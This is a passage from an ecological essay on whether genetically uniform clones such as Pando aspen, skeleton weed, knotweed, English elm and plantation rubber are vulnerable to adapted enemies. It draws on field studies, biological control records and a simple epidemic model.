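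Hörandl concludes that studies of plants do not support the enemy explanation. In alpine hawkweed, for instance, seed-eating insects attacked sexual and apomictic plants about equally, and attacks did not decline towards the north. Large surveys have also not found that plants are generally eaten less at high latitudes. But Hörandl overstates the dandelion study's result by describing it as no difference in rust or soil microbes. The study found differences in the expected direction but had too few sites to tell whether they were real.

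Colonising ability is therefore the best-supported explanation for the northern clones. Having fewer enemies may have helped them, but the dandelion evidence does not show that this was necessary.

### Browsing and fencing in Pando

Pando has survived for many centuries among its enemies in its native range, which is direct evidence that a very large clone can endure without enemy release.

A healthy aspen stand should have trunks of every age and plenty of suckers, the new stems that grow from its roots. But in much of Pando, mule deer and cattle have for decades eaten the suckers before they could grow out of reach. The old trunks are now near the end of their normal lifespan, with few young ones to replace them.

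In the late 1980s, managers cleared small patches of Pando to stimulate new growth, according to a 2022 brief from the Western Aspen Alliance, a research group at Utah State University. Many suckers came up, but animals ate all of them. After another cut in 1992, managers put up an eight-foot fence, and the suckers behind it survived.

In late 2013 the Forest Service fenced another part of the clone, about 14% of its total area. Rogers and Gale (2017), in *Restoration of the iconic Pando aspen clone*, counted suckers in 21 plots inside this fence and six just outside it. In the first year they found 97 suckers inside and six outside. Two years later there were 428 inside, none browsed, and 12 outside, all browsed. Burning, shrub removal or tree cutting in some of the fenced plots increased the number of suckers further, but fencing alone produced enough to replace the dying trunks.

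In the first year, the fenced plots already had significantly more suckers per hectare than the other area. The number of suckers in the fenced plots still more than quadrupled after the fence went up, and browsing there stopped completely.

Rogers and McAvoy (2018), in *Mule deer impede Pando's recovery*, extended the survey to 65 plots across the whole clone. By then managers had fenced a third area, partly reusing the 1992 fence, but deer were getting through the fencing.

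| Part of Pando | Young stems up to 2 m tall, per hectare | Share of young stems browsed | Thin stems over 2 m tall, per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | 299 | 55% | 16 |
| 2013 fence | 1,698 | 0% | 60 |
| 2014 fence (leaky) | 151 | 24% | 1,204 |

Foresters often treat about 1,200 young stems per hectare as the minimum for replacing an aspen stand, and only the area with the sound fence exceeded that density. The leaky fence had no measurable benefit. All the taller stems behind it had grown up after the 1992 cut, when that part of the fence was new.

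Pando's uniformity makes this comparison more informative than it would be in an ordinary forest, because inherited differences cannot explain why one area recovered and another did not. Soil, shade and past management still differ between areas, and the fences were not placed at random. But plots with more deer droppings had fewer young stems, and suckers survived after 1992 only where a fence protected them. Browsing is very probably the main reason unfenced parts of Pando failed to regrow.

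Researchers disagree about how much of the damage cattle cause. Rogers and McAvoy mainly blame deer. The Western Watersheds Project, a group that wants livestock removed from the area, set up motion-sensing cameras in 2018 in the unfenced parts of Pando and in neighbouring groves. In the group's report, *What's Eating the Pando Clone?*, Ratner, Molvar and colleagues (2019) calculated that cattle used the sites 4.5 times as much in two weeks as deer did in six months. By the end of those two weeks, animals had eaten 70–90% of the year's growth of ground vegetation. Most of that vegetation was not aspen, but cattle may still harm the suckers indirectly by leaving deer with little else to eat.

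In their first year, Rogers and Gale counted 219 deposits from cattle and only one pile from deer, but deer pellets are small and easy to miss, so the counts do not settle which animal does more of the browsing. Browsing also suppresses suckers in the unfenced parts of Pando that are closed to cattle, so removing cattle alone would probably not be enough. *Differential effects of herbivory on aspen forest regeneration and recruitment* found that deer, elk and cattle all suppress young aspens, and that deer do the most harm for the amount they eat.

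### Would genetic variety protect Pando?

Deer and cattle are generalists, so they can damage Pando without adapting to its genotype, and they would also feed on a stand of many aspen genotypes. Ratner and colleagues cite a survey of 77 aspen stands in the Book Cliffs, elsewhere in Utah, in which only three were producing enough young trees to sustain themselves. Browsing was a major cause of this shortfall. YubaNet's *Is the West losing its treasured quaking aspen?* (2026) reports on a decade-long study in which aspens in the American West were dying three times faster than they were regrowing, and hotter, drier conditions were a growing threat. Pando's difficulties are therefore common among aspens and are poor evidence that its uniformity is to blame.

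Aspens make bitter compounds that deter browsing animals, and the amount depends largely on genotype. Rogers and McAvoy suggest that Pando makes relatively little and has relied instead on growing quickly out of reach, although nobody has tested this. If they are right, a mixed stand might include some better-defended trees that deer would eat last. But these compounds don't protect aspens enough when browsing is heavy, so genetic variety would probably slow the damage without stopping it.

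People have also removed many of the predators that once hunted deer in the region and banned hunting around the campground and cabins near Pando, making the area a refuge where deer have, in effect, been released from their own enemies. Pando's long survival shows that it could withstand past browsing, which may have been much lighter or less constant than today's.

### Disease in Pando

Disease is a better test of the argument against uniformity, because fungi and bacteria are more likely than deer to specialise on particular genotypes. Aspen clones differ visibly in resistance to some diseases. In a bad year for ink spot, a fungal leaf disease, one clone may stay green while its neighbour turns brown.

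Pando does have diseases. Ratner and colleagues, citing an earlier genetic study, name sooty-bark canker, a fungal infection, as one cause of its recent decline, along with browsing and property development. Friends of Pando, a charity that helps the Forest Service look after the clone, is more optimistic. In *Is Pando Ok?*, it reports that Pando has several diseases common to all aspens, but argues that the clone must be resistant because its genes have stayed nearly the same for thousands of years while diseases have kept evolving.

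Pando's survival shows that a large clone can last a long time among native pathogens, but nobody knows how often this happens, because nobody knows how many aspen clones of similar size disease has killed. Pando could also survive substantial harm from disease, because its roots can replace trunks that a fungus kills, provided that animals don't eat the new suckers. Fungal disease could therefore be tolerable in a fenced part of the clone but contribute to its decline in an unfenced part.

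Nobody has yet mapped disease across the whole Pando clone. Friends of Pando and its partner agencies planned a health assessment for 2026. A comparison with nearby smaller clones would be particularly useful, because disease should kill trunks faster in Pando if pathogens have adapted to the most common genotype.

### Pando's latest condition

Paul Rogers, the ecologist who led all these surveys, remeasured 64 of the plots for *Pando's pulse* (2022) and found that the trends had continued. He described the clone as "breaking up" into areas with different futures. According to Gilbert's *Pando in Pieces*, about 16% of the clone had adequate fencing and was producing new trees, more than a third had a fence that managers had only recently repaired, and about half had no fence. Rogers doubts that fences alone are a good solution, because they produce a stand of trees that are all the same age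 and do not reduce the surplus of deer and cattle.

A Forest Service specialist was more hopeful, telling The Salt Lake Tribune that about 90% of the stand was recovering (*Once given a death sentence, Utah’s Pando aspen grove*, 2023). This is hard to reconcile with Rogers's figures, unless the specialist was counting areas where suckers had appeared but had not yet grown out of reach of browsing animals.

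Protection has improved greatly since then. Friends of Pando reports that cattle grazing ended throughout the clone in 2024 and that a project completed in 2025 brought the fenced share to about 80%. In May 2026 the group and its partners counted 427 healthy stems in a half-acre plot that had produced little for decades. That is about 2,100 per hectare, within the range Utah's restoration guidelines set for a fully regenerating stand, and the group says Pando is not dying.

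The result matches what happened behind the intact fences in 1992 and 2013, although one plot cannot represent 43 hectares and Friends of Pando raises money for the work it is assessing. The group is right that nobody has made a complete count of Pando's stems, so the size of any long-term decline is uncertain. Rogers's case does not depend on such a count, because aerial photographs from 1939 to 2011 show the canopy thinning and gaps staying open. It seems most likely that Pando was failing to replace itself across much of its area and that most of it now has a good chance of recovering. If so, the clone's immediate future depends mainly on whether people maintain the fences or reduce the number of deer.

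### Mud snails at home and abroad

The New Zealand mud snail, a freshwater snail a few millimetres long, shows what happens to a particular clone as its enemies adapt to it, which dandelions and Pando do not. In its native lakes, sexual snails often live alongside many asexual, all-female clones. Parasitic worms called trematodes infect them, and the most common one sterilises its host. Verhoeven and Biere cite surveys by the biologist Curtis Lively in which sexual snails were more common where parasites were more common. They add that similar surveys of other animals have had mixed results.

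Dybdahl and Lively (1998), in *Host-parasite coevolution*, followed the snail clones in one New Zealand lake for five years. Parasites came to infect common clones disproportionately, but only after a delay, as we would expect if the parasites needed time to adapt. In the laboratory, parasites from the lake also infected recently common clones more easily than rare ones. Common clones in the lake might have had more infections only because they lived in places with more parasites, but the laboratory experiment exposed all the snails equally.

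*The maintenance of sex, clonal dynamics, and host-parasite coevolution in a mixed population of sexual and asexual snails* (Jokela, Dybdahl and Lively, 2009) describes a lake that contained both sexual snails and clones. Within seven to ten years, clones that had been rare almost completely replaced the most common ones, while the sexual snails persisted. The common clones were more resistant to infection at first, which may be how they became common. They then became more susceptible to parasites from their own lake but not to parasites from elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the local parasites had adapted to them, because snails that had merely become weaker should have been easier for both groups of parasites to infect.

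The snail has spread abroad with very little genetic variation. In *The absence of genotypic diversity in a successful parthenogenetic invader*, Dybdahl and Drown (2011) found that a single clone was responsible for most of its invasion of the western United States. In New Zealand, a clone that common would be a prime target for the local trematodes, but those parasites have not become established in American rivers. This supports the view that a uniform population is safe only while adapted enemies are absent.

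The comparison is still between places that differ in food, temperature and predators as well as parasites. The American invasion is also only a few decades old. In New Zealand, a common clone weakened by parasites loses ground to other snails within a few years, whereas the American clone has few competitors of its own species to replace it. Parasites might therefore make the American clone scarcer without ending its dominance.

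The presence of rivals may also help explain why Pando has lasted much longer than a common snail clone. Snails live for only a year or two, so even a small disadvantage soon changes which clone is most common. Pando already occupies its ground, and aspen seedlings rarely establish in the shade of a mature stand. A disease that made Pando somewhat less vigorous than its neighbours might take many centuries to displace it, and one that only stopped it from setting seed would hardly affect it.

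## What happened when adapted enemies reached clones

The mud snail clone in American rivers has not yet been exposed to its old parasites, but several other clones have been exposed to a damaging enemy. Deliberate releases are the closest thing to a test, because biologists know which enemy they released, where it came from and how common the plant was beforehand. Diseases that arrived by accident have caused more famous losses, such as the death of Britain's elms, but it is harder to tell how much uniformity contributed to them.

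### Skeleton weed in Australia

Skeleton weed (*Chondrilla juncea*) is a wiry Eurasian relative of the dandelion, and like many dandelions it makes seed by apomixis. *Biological control of skeleton weed*, a history by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, dates the first Australian record to 1917, near Wagga Wagga, New South Wales. The plant probably arrived with grapevine rootstock. Ploughs cut its roots into pieces that each grew into a new plant, and wind carried its seeds to new districts. In dry seasons it could reduce wheat yields by 80%, and farmers in several areas stopped growing wheat. By the 1950s Australians considered it their worst weed.

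Three genetically distinct forms grow in Australia. Botanists call them A, B and C and tell them apart by leaf width. Because the plants reproduce without sex, each form is probably a single clone or close to one. Form A, with the narrowest leaves, was the most common and caused most of the trouble.

In 1966 CSIRO set up a unit in Montpellier, France, to study the weed in its native range. Researchers there found that native populations were 10 to 100 times smaller than Australian ones, and that a rust fungus, *Puccinia chondrillina*, was particularly effective at keeping the plant scarce. Climate and farming also differ between the two regions, so the rust may not explain the whole gap. Still, these findings were a good reason to expect the fungus to damage Australian plants if it arrived.

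However, the first rust samples the team collected did not attack form A. The team extended its search eastwards, and the plant pathologist Siraj Hasan found a strain at Vieste, in Italy, that attacked it. Australia allowed the strain's release in 1971, after three years of tests on other plants. If one of the earlier strains had reached Australia by accident, form A would have stayed healthy, and a survey could have recorded the rust as present but harmless.

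The Italian strain caused a severe epidemic, repeatedly attacking the stems and often killing them. Over nine or ten years the roots used up their reserves, almost no new plants replaced the dead ones, and the population fell sharply. A mite and a gall midge that CSIRO released in the same year weakened the plants further.

Burdon, Groves and Cullen (1981), in *The impact of biological control on the distribution and abundance of Chondrilla juncea*, tracked all three forms in south-eastern Australia from 1968 to 1980, starting before the release of the Italian rust. Form A became less abundant, while forms B and C spread. The rust attacks neither B nor C, so they serve as a comparison group. Weather and farming may also have changed over those years, but they should have affected all three forms in roughly the same way.

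The team also tested the rust directly in a replacement series, which keeps the total number of plants constant and varies the proportions of two types. Without the rust, forms A and C competed equally. When the researchers regularly infected form A, its dry weight fell substantially and that of form C rose by at least 10%. The rust helps form C indirectly, probably because weakened neighbours take up less water and nitrogen.

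CSIRO reports that forms B and C later spread through most of form A's old territory but have not caused the same problems, possibly because they are less competitive. The experiment did not include form B, and its results for form C do not support that explanation, although results from pots or plots may not predict well what happens in a wheat field.

Form A spread for half a century, then declined within a decade of meeting a rust strain that could infect it. This is one of the clearest cases in which a clone's success depended on the absence of an adapted enemy. Keane and Crawley warned that an imported enemy may do more damage than it did at home, but this rust already appeared to have a large effect there.

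The case is much weaker evidence that enemies adapt to common clones without human help. CSIRO searched for a strain that could infect form A because form A was the main problem. Without that search, such a strain might have taken far longer to evolve and arrive, or might never have done so.

The spread of forms B and C in Australia was an unplanned test of how fast the rust adapts, because any mutant able to infect them would have had a growing supply of hosts. CSIRO also kept releasing new strains until 1996, but none controlled either form. More than 50 years after the rust's release, *Skeleton weed rust fungus*, a guide from Western Australia's agriculture department (DPIRD), still describes it as attacking only one of the three forms. In New Zealand, by contrast, parasites adapted to common snail clones within about a decade. One possible reason is that the Australian rust descends from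 a few imported strains and so had little genetic variation.

The same enemies have also reduced skeleton weed in the United States. *Effect of introduced biological control organisms on the density of Chondrilla juncea* reports that the weed's density fell by 56% to 87% at three sites in California. The rust was apparently the most damaging of the three enemies released. According to the Integrated Weed Control Project at Washington State University, a few American populations resist one strain of the rust. But the weed also survived at the California sites, where no resistant form is mentioned, so a successful enemy can make a clone much scarcer without eliminating it.

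### A sterile fern and its weevil

*Salvinia molesta* is a floating fern from south-eastern Brazil that can cover whole lakes. It is sterile even in its native range and spreads only when pieces break off, so the plants that people have carried around the tropics may all belong to one clone.

Biologists at first confused the floating fern *Salvinia molesta* with a related species and collected insects from that relative, in the wrong part of South America. These insects did little to control the fern. In the late 1970s botanists located its true native range, and researchers found a weevil there, *Cyrtobagous salviniae*, whose adults eat the fern's buds and whose larvae tunnel through its stems. They released the weevil in 1980 on Lake Moondarra in Queensland, where it destroyed nearly all of the fern in little more than a year. It has since controlled the fern in many other countries.

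The weevils took longer to succeed on the Sepik River in Papua New Guinea, where the salvinia fern contained too little nitrogen for them to multiply. They became established only after researchers fertilised some of the plants. An enemy that can eat a clone may therefore still fail if the clone contains too few nutrients.

As with skeleton weed, researchers had to find the right enemy, but this one seems to have matched the species rather than a particular genotype. A genetically varied population of the fern might have collapsed just as fast, but nobody can test this because *S. molesta* has no sexual populations. The fern persists alongside the weevil in Brazil, which suggests that a clone and its specialist enemy can coexist for a long time at low density.

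### Are clonal weeds easier to control?

Two successes prove little, because biologists write more about biological control programmes that work than about those that fail. Comparing many programmes is a better way to tell whether clonal weeds are controlled more often than sexual ones.

Burdon and Marshall (1981), in *Biological control and the reproductive mode of weeds*, compared 81 attempts at biological control. The attempts were effective significantly more often against asexual species than against sexual ones, as expected if genetic uniformity makes a species more vulnerable to its enemies.

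Chaboudez and Sheppard re-examined the question in the mid-1990s and found that success did not depend on how a weed reproduced. According to Julien's *Choosing the target weed*, they objected that the earlier work used an unrepresentative sample of weeds and based its conclusion only on a correlation.

Later researchers have mostly sided with Burdon and Marshall. Paynter and colleagues (2012), in *Plant traits predict the success of weed biocontrol*, compiled measurements of the effects of programmes against 80 weed species. They could predict the outcome fairly well from three traits:

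- whether the weed lived in water or wetland, or on dry land
- whether it reproduced sexually or asexually
- whether people regarded it as a major weed in its native range.

Biological control was highly effective against asexual water plants that were not major weeds in their native range, and most programmes against weeds with the opposite traits failed. The link with weediness in the native range fits enemy release well. A plant that causes little trouble at home may be scarce there because of its enemies, so bringing those enemies to the introduced range should help, whereas a plant that is already a pest at home can thrive despite them.

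The largest analysis, *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds* (Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2024), used releases of insects and mites from a world catalogue that records failures as well as successes. Of 1,457 releases, 501 never led to an established population. Researchers could judge the effects of 881 of those that did. Of these, 199 (23%) had a heavy impact, meaning the weed needed no other treatment, while 373 (42%) had a slight impact or none. Overall, about one release in seven had a heavy impact. Biologists had chosen these enemies from the weed's native range to control it, so most introduced plants can clearly survive the arrival of an old enemy.

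Heavy control was most common for weeds that spread only vegetatively, by fragments, runners or rhizomes, and least common for those that spread only by seed. Panta and colleagues grouped apomictic seed with sexual seed, so they compared vegetative spread with seed rather than clones with sexual plants. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that genetic uniformity made weeds easier to control. Seeds can protect a weed even without genetic variety, because they can lie in the soil for years while the enemy above ground runs out of food.

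Habitat could also explain part of the result. Many vegetative weeds live in water, where releases had heavy impacts more often than on land. The catalogue includes only ten species of water plants, and 118 of the 243 releases against them targeted water hyacinth. Panta and colleagues tested each trait separately because they had too few cases to analyse combinations. Paynter and colleagues included both habitat and reproduction in their model, which makes it more likely that asexual reproduction matters independently of habitat.

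Panta and colleagues also left out fungi and other pathogens. A leaf-eating beetle may do about equally well on most genotypes of its host, whereas a rust often infects only some genotypes. If uniformity makes a weed easier to control, the effect should be strongest in the pathogen programmes they excluded.

Asexual weeds probably succumb to biological control more often than sexual ones, but the analyses supporting this are less independent than their number suggests because they draw on many of the same programmes. None of them establishes that a lack of genetic variety is the reason. A better test would be to release the same enemy on clonal and sexual populations of one species.

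### The psyllid that failed to control knotweed

Japanese knotweed in Europe should be an easy target for insects and disease, because it is probably a single clone and the species suffers far more from both in Asia. Researchers selected *Aphalara itadori*, a small sap-sucking insect (a psyllid) that feeds only on knotweeds, from the many insects and fungi that attack the plant in Japan.

Kurose, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the insect's release in Britain in *Seeking better versions of the same agent Aphalara itadori*. The British government approved the release in 2010. The first insects came from Mount Aso on Kyushu, the same island as Nagasaki, so they had probably evolved on close relatives of the European clone. They reproduced at several sites and some survived the winter, but they did not form lasting populations.

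In *Updates on Biocontrol Initiatives for Great Britain* (2024), Wood, Djeddour and colleagues at the research organisation CABI blame the climate. They explain that too few psyllids survived each winter for the population to persist, so the insects never became dense enough to affect the knotweed. Kurose and colleagues therefore used a climate model to look for parts of Japan with a climate closer to Britain's than Kyushu's is. In 2019 the search led to Murakami, in the north of Japan's main island, where psyllids were severely curling knotweed leaves. The Netherlands approved releases of this strain in 2020, and Britain and Canada followed in 2021.

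Strains of the psyllid differ in which knotweed suits them best, as EPPO's *Biological control of Fallopia species using the psyllid Aphalara itadori* (2023) describes. (EPPO is the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization.)

| Where the psyllids came from | Knotweeds growing there | Knotweed they did best on |
|---|---|---|
| Kyushu, southern Japan | Japanese | Japanese |
| Hokkaido, northern Japan | Mostly giant | Giant |
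| Murakami, central Japan | Japanese and giant | Hybrid |

When researchers gave Murakami psyllids only one kind of knotweed, twice as many adults emerged from the hybrid as from either parent species. The insects shortened the stems of all three plants, but they reduced rhizome mass only in the hybrid and giant knotweed, not in Japanese knotweed. Knotweed survives the winter and spreads through its rhizomes, so shorter stems alone may do little to a stand. A longer experiment might have given a different result, because a plant that loses growth every summer could eventually deplete its reserves, as skeleton weed did.

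Early results in Britain match these tests. Wood and colleagues found damage at both of the first Murakami release sites, but it was severe only on the hybrid. In 2023 they also found psyllids in their winter form in the hybrid stand, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that a lasting population has established.

In June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture also authorised permits to release the strain, announcing in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of a Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment* that release would have no significant impact on the environment. The assessment is about safety and does not show that the insects will control knotweed. Releases are to be gradual and monitored. The applicant had argued that the new strain suits the American climate and day length better, and that the older strains had adapted to the laboratory. Laboratory breeding, as well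 as climate, may therefore have contributed to the failure in Britain.

The Kyushu psyllid is a good counterexample to the claim that a uniform population must collapse once a specialist enemy arrives. But the insects never became numerous enough in Britain to test whether the knotweed clone can resist them, because knotweed tolerates British conditions better than they do. A clone with a general-purpose genotype may be able to settle in climates where its specialist enemies can't, and it would then remain free of them even after people introduced them.

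The Murakami strain of the psyllid harms hybrid knotweed more than the European clone, even though the hybrid is genetically more varied. How well the insect grows on each kind of knotweed seems to matter more than how varied the population is. If the psyllid suppresses hybrids and does little to the clone, the clone could spread, as form C of skeleton weed did when the rust weakened form A.

A fungus might be a tougher test. *Mycosphaerella polygoni-cuspidati* causes leaf spots on knotweed in Japan, where it evolved with the plant. *Exploiting exotic pathogens as mycoherbicides against invasive alien weeds* (Kurose, Seier and Evans, 2024) reviews research on two ways of using it. In classical biological control, people release an enemy and rely on it to multiply and spread. A mycoherbicide is a fungus that people apply in large amounts, much like a chemical weedkiller. Repeated application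 could avoid the psyllid's problem, because the fungus would not have to maintain itself from year to year. But success would then be weaker evidence of what would happen if the disease arrived without human help.

### English elm and Dutch elm disease

English elm was once one of the most familiar trees in the English countryside. Gil, Fuentes-Utrilla and colleagues used genetic and historical evidence to trace it to a single clone in *Phylogeography English elm is a 2,000-year-old Roman clone* (2004). The Romans took it from Italy to Spain and Portugal, and from there to Britain, to support and train grapevines. The tree sets no seed but sends up many suckers from its roots, so the clone remained the core of the English elm population for 2,000 years.

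In the 1970s Dutch elm disease, a fungal infection that bark beetles carry from tree to tree, killed more than 25 million elms in Britain. English elm suffered most. Gil and colleagues suggest that the abundance of this one susceptible variety may have helped the disease spread quickly, but their evidence concerns the tree's origin, not the course of the epidemic.

Dutch elm disease appeared in Europe only in the early twentieth century, so the elm's long success in Britain was not a result of leaving the disease behind in Italy. An epidemic that began in Britain in the 1920s killed far fewer trees than the one in the 1970s, when a more aggressive fungus had arrived. The same clone faced both epidemics. Its survival of the first, and of the many centuries before it, was poor evidence of how it would fare against a fungus it had never been exposed to. The same caution applies to the argument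 that Pando must be resistant to disease because it is old.

Genetic uniformity cannot fully explain why English elms are susceptible to Dutch elm disease, although Dunedin City Council, which looks after surviving English elms in New Zealand, attributes their susceptibility to a complete lack of genetic diversity. American elms reproduce by seed and are genetically varied, but they too died by the millions after the disease reached the United States in 1931, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *Hidden elm population may hold genes to combat Dutch elm disease*. Neither species had evolved with the fungus, and resistance was rare in both. Genetic variety protects a population in an epidemic only if a good share of its genotypes can resist the disease.

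Genetic variety may matter more after Dutch elm disease has struck. American nurseries have introduced a very few elms with some tolerance of the disease, and botanists have found wild elms with half the usual number of chromosomes, which may be useful to breeders. Seedlings can also combine partial resistance from two parents. English elm cannot produce such variety without help because it sets no seed.

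The elm clone has survived so far, although the epidemic was catastrophic for mature trees. Dunedin City Council notes that a few old trees remain in England, where the species otherwise survives mainly as suckers that usually become infected in turn. The beetles breed in the bark of larger stems, so a young sucker can often grow for years before the disease kills it, and the roots then produce more.

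### Rubber trees and South American leaf blight

People have deliberately kept South American leaf blight, the rubber tree's most serious disease, out of Asia's plantations. The tree comes from the Amazon, and British collectors took its seeds to Asia in the 1870s, but the blight did not come with them. Most commercial plantations in Asia now consist of grafted clones. Asia produces more than 90% of the world's natural rubber, according to Hashim's *South American Leaf Blight (Microcyclus ulei) of Hevea Rubber*, a booklet for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

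The blight is a fungus that infects young leaves, which blacken and fall. Repeated attacks thin a tree's canopy, cut its latex yield and can kill it. In Asia a rubber tree is usually ready for tapping within six years, but where the blight is present it may take up to 13 years.

Plantations in the tree's native region have repeatedly failed. Companies abandoned estates in Suriname in 1918 and in Panama in 1941, each after six or seven years. A later Brazilian government programme ended ahead of schedule in 1986. By then, the blight had seriously affected about 100,000 of the programme's 150,000 hectares.

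The best-known failure was Fordlandia, which the Ford Motor Company founded in the Brazilian Amazon in 1928 and abandoned in 1933. Hashim records that Ford planted it with seeds from the regions around three rivers, so its trees were not a clone. Ford's second estate, at Belterra, contained both local and Asian material, and South American leaf blight ruined it too. Ayu, Arifin and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity Risk of South American Leaf Blight caused by Microcyclus ulei*, blame genetic uniformity for the speed of the South American epidemics, but growing one species in dense stands was evidently enough for an epidemic, at least when few of the trees were resistant. In the forest, rubber trees grow scattered among many other species, which makes it harder for spores to reach the next host.

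Uniformity is still a problem for growers who plant resistant clones. According to Hashim, new races of the blight fungus have appeared and overcome the resistance of certain clones. A researcher had identified four races by 1966, and a later estimate put the number at up to 50. This is the result expected from the argument against uniformity. The skeleton weed rust, by contrast, has not overcome the resistance of forms B and C in half a century. The blight is in its native range, where it is genetically diverse, whereas the rust in Australia came from a few introductions.

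Ayu and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the blight was still confined to the American tropics and that Indonesia was free of it. EPPO's *Pseudocercospora ulei (MICCUL)*, which uses the fungus's newer name, lists official surveys in Singapore that began in 2005 and had not found it by 2017. Many introduced plants slowly accumulate enemies, but rubber has grown in Asia for about 150 years without acquiring its worst one.

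The ocean explains part of this, and quarantine probably explains some of the rest. Asian and Pacific countries created a joint plant protection commission in 1956, under an agreement with specific rules for importing rubber plants. Travellers could carry live spores. In a test cited by Hashim, nearly a third of the spores left on cloth for a week could still germinate. Infected planting material is a greater risk, because it may show no symptoms. Ayu and colleagues think wind could also carry spores between continents, but they consider this less likely.

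Much of Asia would suit the blight if it arrived, because the climate in the main growing areas resembles that of the worst-affected parts of Brazil and the clones grown in Asia are susceptible. The botanist Richard Evans Schultes predicted that an outbreak would cripple the South-East Asian industry within five years. His prediction has not been tested, and the outcome would depend on how quickly governments found and destroyed the first infected trees. In Brazil the disease is less serious in states with a longer dry season, such as São Paulo and Mato Grosso, so some Asian plantations might also escape the worst of it.

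### Would genetically varied stands have fared better?

To answer this, researchers would need to plant a clone beside a genetically varied stand of the same species and expose both to the same enemy. None of these histories includes that comparison, though Burdon and colleagues' competition experiment comes closest. A simple calculation based on that experiment shows what a mixture might gain.

Suppose a pure stand of either form of skeleton weed produces 100 units of growth when healthy and 40 when a matching rust infects it. The fall of 60% is an assumption, chosen for illustration. Suppose also that in an even mixture, the resistant half grows 10% more because its neighbours are weaker, as in the experiment. The mixture then produces

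½ × 40 + ½ × 110 = 75

whichever form the rust attacks. If the arriving strain is equally likely to match either form, a pure stand produces 40 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 70. The mixture does only slightly better on average, but it avoids the worst outcome. This resembles Paplauskas's finding that diversity made infection in asexual hosts less variable.

The advantage of a mixture grows if enemies are more likely to match common genotypes, or if resistant plants slow the epidemic by catching spores that would otherwise land on susceptible ones. It disappears if the enemy can attack every genotype in the mixture, as the salvinia weevil might have done. If only one tree in a hundred resists a disease, a stand of a hundred different trees will probably contain a survivor or two, but the stand will be lost almost as surely as a clone.

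Himalayan balsam in Britain, an annual plant that spreads by seed, is a rough contrast to skeleton weed. Wood and colleagues report that two strains of a rust fungus, from India and Pakistan, have been released against it since 2014. Neither infects every British population, so the team must test plants from each site before releasing the fungus there, and it has gone back to Pakistan for more strains. In Australia, a single strain greatly reduced form A of skeleton weed across a huge area. Balsam's variety has clearly made it harder to control, but the two plants differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much diversity helps. The variety may also be between populations that are each fairly uniform, and any such population would still be vulnerable to the right strain.

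The cases are also a biased sample. People remember the elm because millions of trees died, but few would record the arrival of a fungus that only spotted some leaves. The biological control catalogue is more balanced because it includes failures, but biologists choose agents that are likely to do harm and often release them repeatedly, so an enemy that arrives by chance is probably less likely to control its host. Over a few centuries, though, a widespread clone may encounter many such enemies, and only one has to be as damaging as the fungus that killed the elms.

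## A simple model of when uniformity is safe

A clone's fate depends on how likely a damaging enemy is to arrive and how far it then spreads. These two risks are hard to tell apart in the histories of skeleton weed and English elm, but a simple model can separate them. The model below is only an illustration, and its round numbers are not estimates for any real plant.

Suppose a large population consists of k equally common genotypes, or types, and each enemy can infect only one of them. An enemy that can infect a particular type is that type's matched enemy. A clonal population has k = 1.

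### How far a matched enemy spreads

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of hosts that each infected host infects while nearly all the others are still healthy. Suppose R is 4 in a clone. In a population of two equally common types, half of the spores that would have caused an infection land on plants they can't infect, so the reproduction number falls to 2. With k equally common types, it falls to R/k.

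*A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) derives a standard equation for r, the share of a population that an epidemic eventually infects:

r = 1 − e^(−Rr)

By the end of the epidemic, the average host has received R × r infectious contacts, and the chance that a given host has received none is e^(−Rr). The equation assumes a large, well-mixed population of equally susceptible hosts that can each catch the disease only once. For a mixture, we replace R with R/k and apply the equation only to the matching type.

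| Number of types | Reproduction number | Share of matching type infected | Share of whole population infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 45% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.8 | no epidemic | no epidemic |

An outbreak always dies out if the reproduction number is 1 or less, so four types would be just enough to stop this enemy.

Lively (2016), in *Coevolutionary Epidemiology*, obtained the same rule from a model in which parasites must match a host's genotype to infect it. When he let the parasites evolve, those that could infect common hosts multiplied, which on average raised the reproduction number above R/k. The number can temporarily fall below R/k when a host type has recently become common and the parasites have not yet adapted to it.

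The share of the most common type can therefore matter more than the number of types. If one type makes up 60% of the population and four others make up 10% each, an enemy matched to the most common type has a reproduction number of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. It infects about 88% of that type and 53% of the whole population, whereas five equally common types would have prevented the epidemic.

Lively also simulated a clone that appears in a sexual population of nine genotypes and reproduces twice as fast. The parasites' average reproduction number was just above 1 before the clone arrived, and it rose more than sixfold as the clone spread. The clone then declined, but the population settled into a stable mixture of clonal and sexual hosts.

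These results depend on how infection works. Lively also considered the opposite case, in which a host resists only the parasites that match it. Diversity then helps the parasites. With as many parasite strains as host types, all equally common, going from two types to five raises the average reproduction number from 2 to 3.2 in the example above. In simulations with this kind of infection, parasites never stopped a clone from taking over. Lively thinks real infections lie between the two extremes, but the experiments that found less disease in diverse populations fit the matching model better.

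### How real mixtures differ

Plant pathologists have used a similar model since 1969. *Epidemiology in Mixed Host Populations* (Garrett and Mundt, 1999) describes its basic rule. If a fraction m of the plants are susceptible and the rest are immune, after n generations of the disease the susceptible plants have mⁿ times as much disease as they would in a pure stand. If half the plants are susceptible, for example, after three generations they have an eighth as much disease as they would in a pure stand.

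This is the R/k rule in another form, but it holds only while healthy tissue is plentiful. Mixing slows an epidemic much more than it protects the susceptible plants in the long run. In the example with R = 4, the epidemic eventually infects 98% of the clone and 80% of the susceptible plants in the two-type mixture, or 40% of the whole mixture. Most of the fall from 98% to 40% comes from the half of the population that the enemy cannot infect.

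Real plants are also not well mixed. Many spores land on the plant that produced them or on its neighbours, so diversity helps less when plants are large or grow in large patches of one genotype. This matters for wild clones because a river valley could contain ten knotweed genets and still give an enemy long stretches of identical host if each genet filled its own section of the bank.

Small experiments can underestimate the benefit of mixing varieties, because spores blow in from nearby pure plots. Garrett and Mundt report that mixing rice varieties across 812 hectares in China reduced the severity of rice blast by 92–95%, while a review of small-plot studies found that mixing reduced disease by only 50% on average. The pooled crop experiments that Gibson and Nguyen analysed may understate the benefit for the same reason, although they overstate it in other ways.

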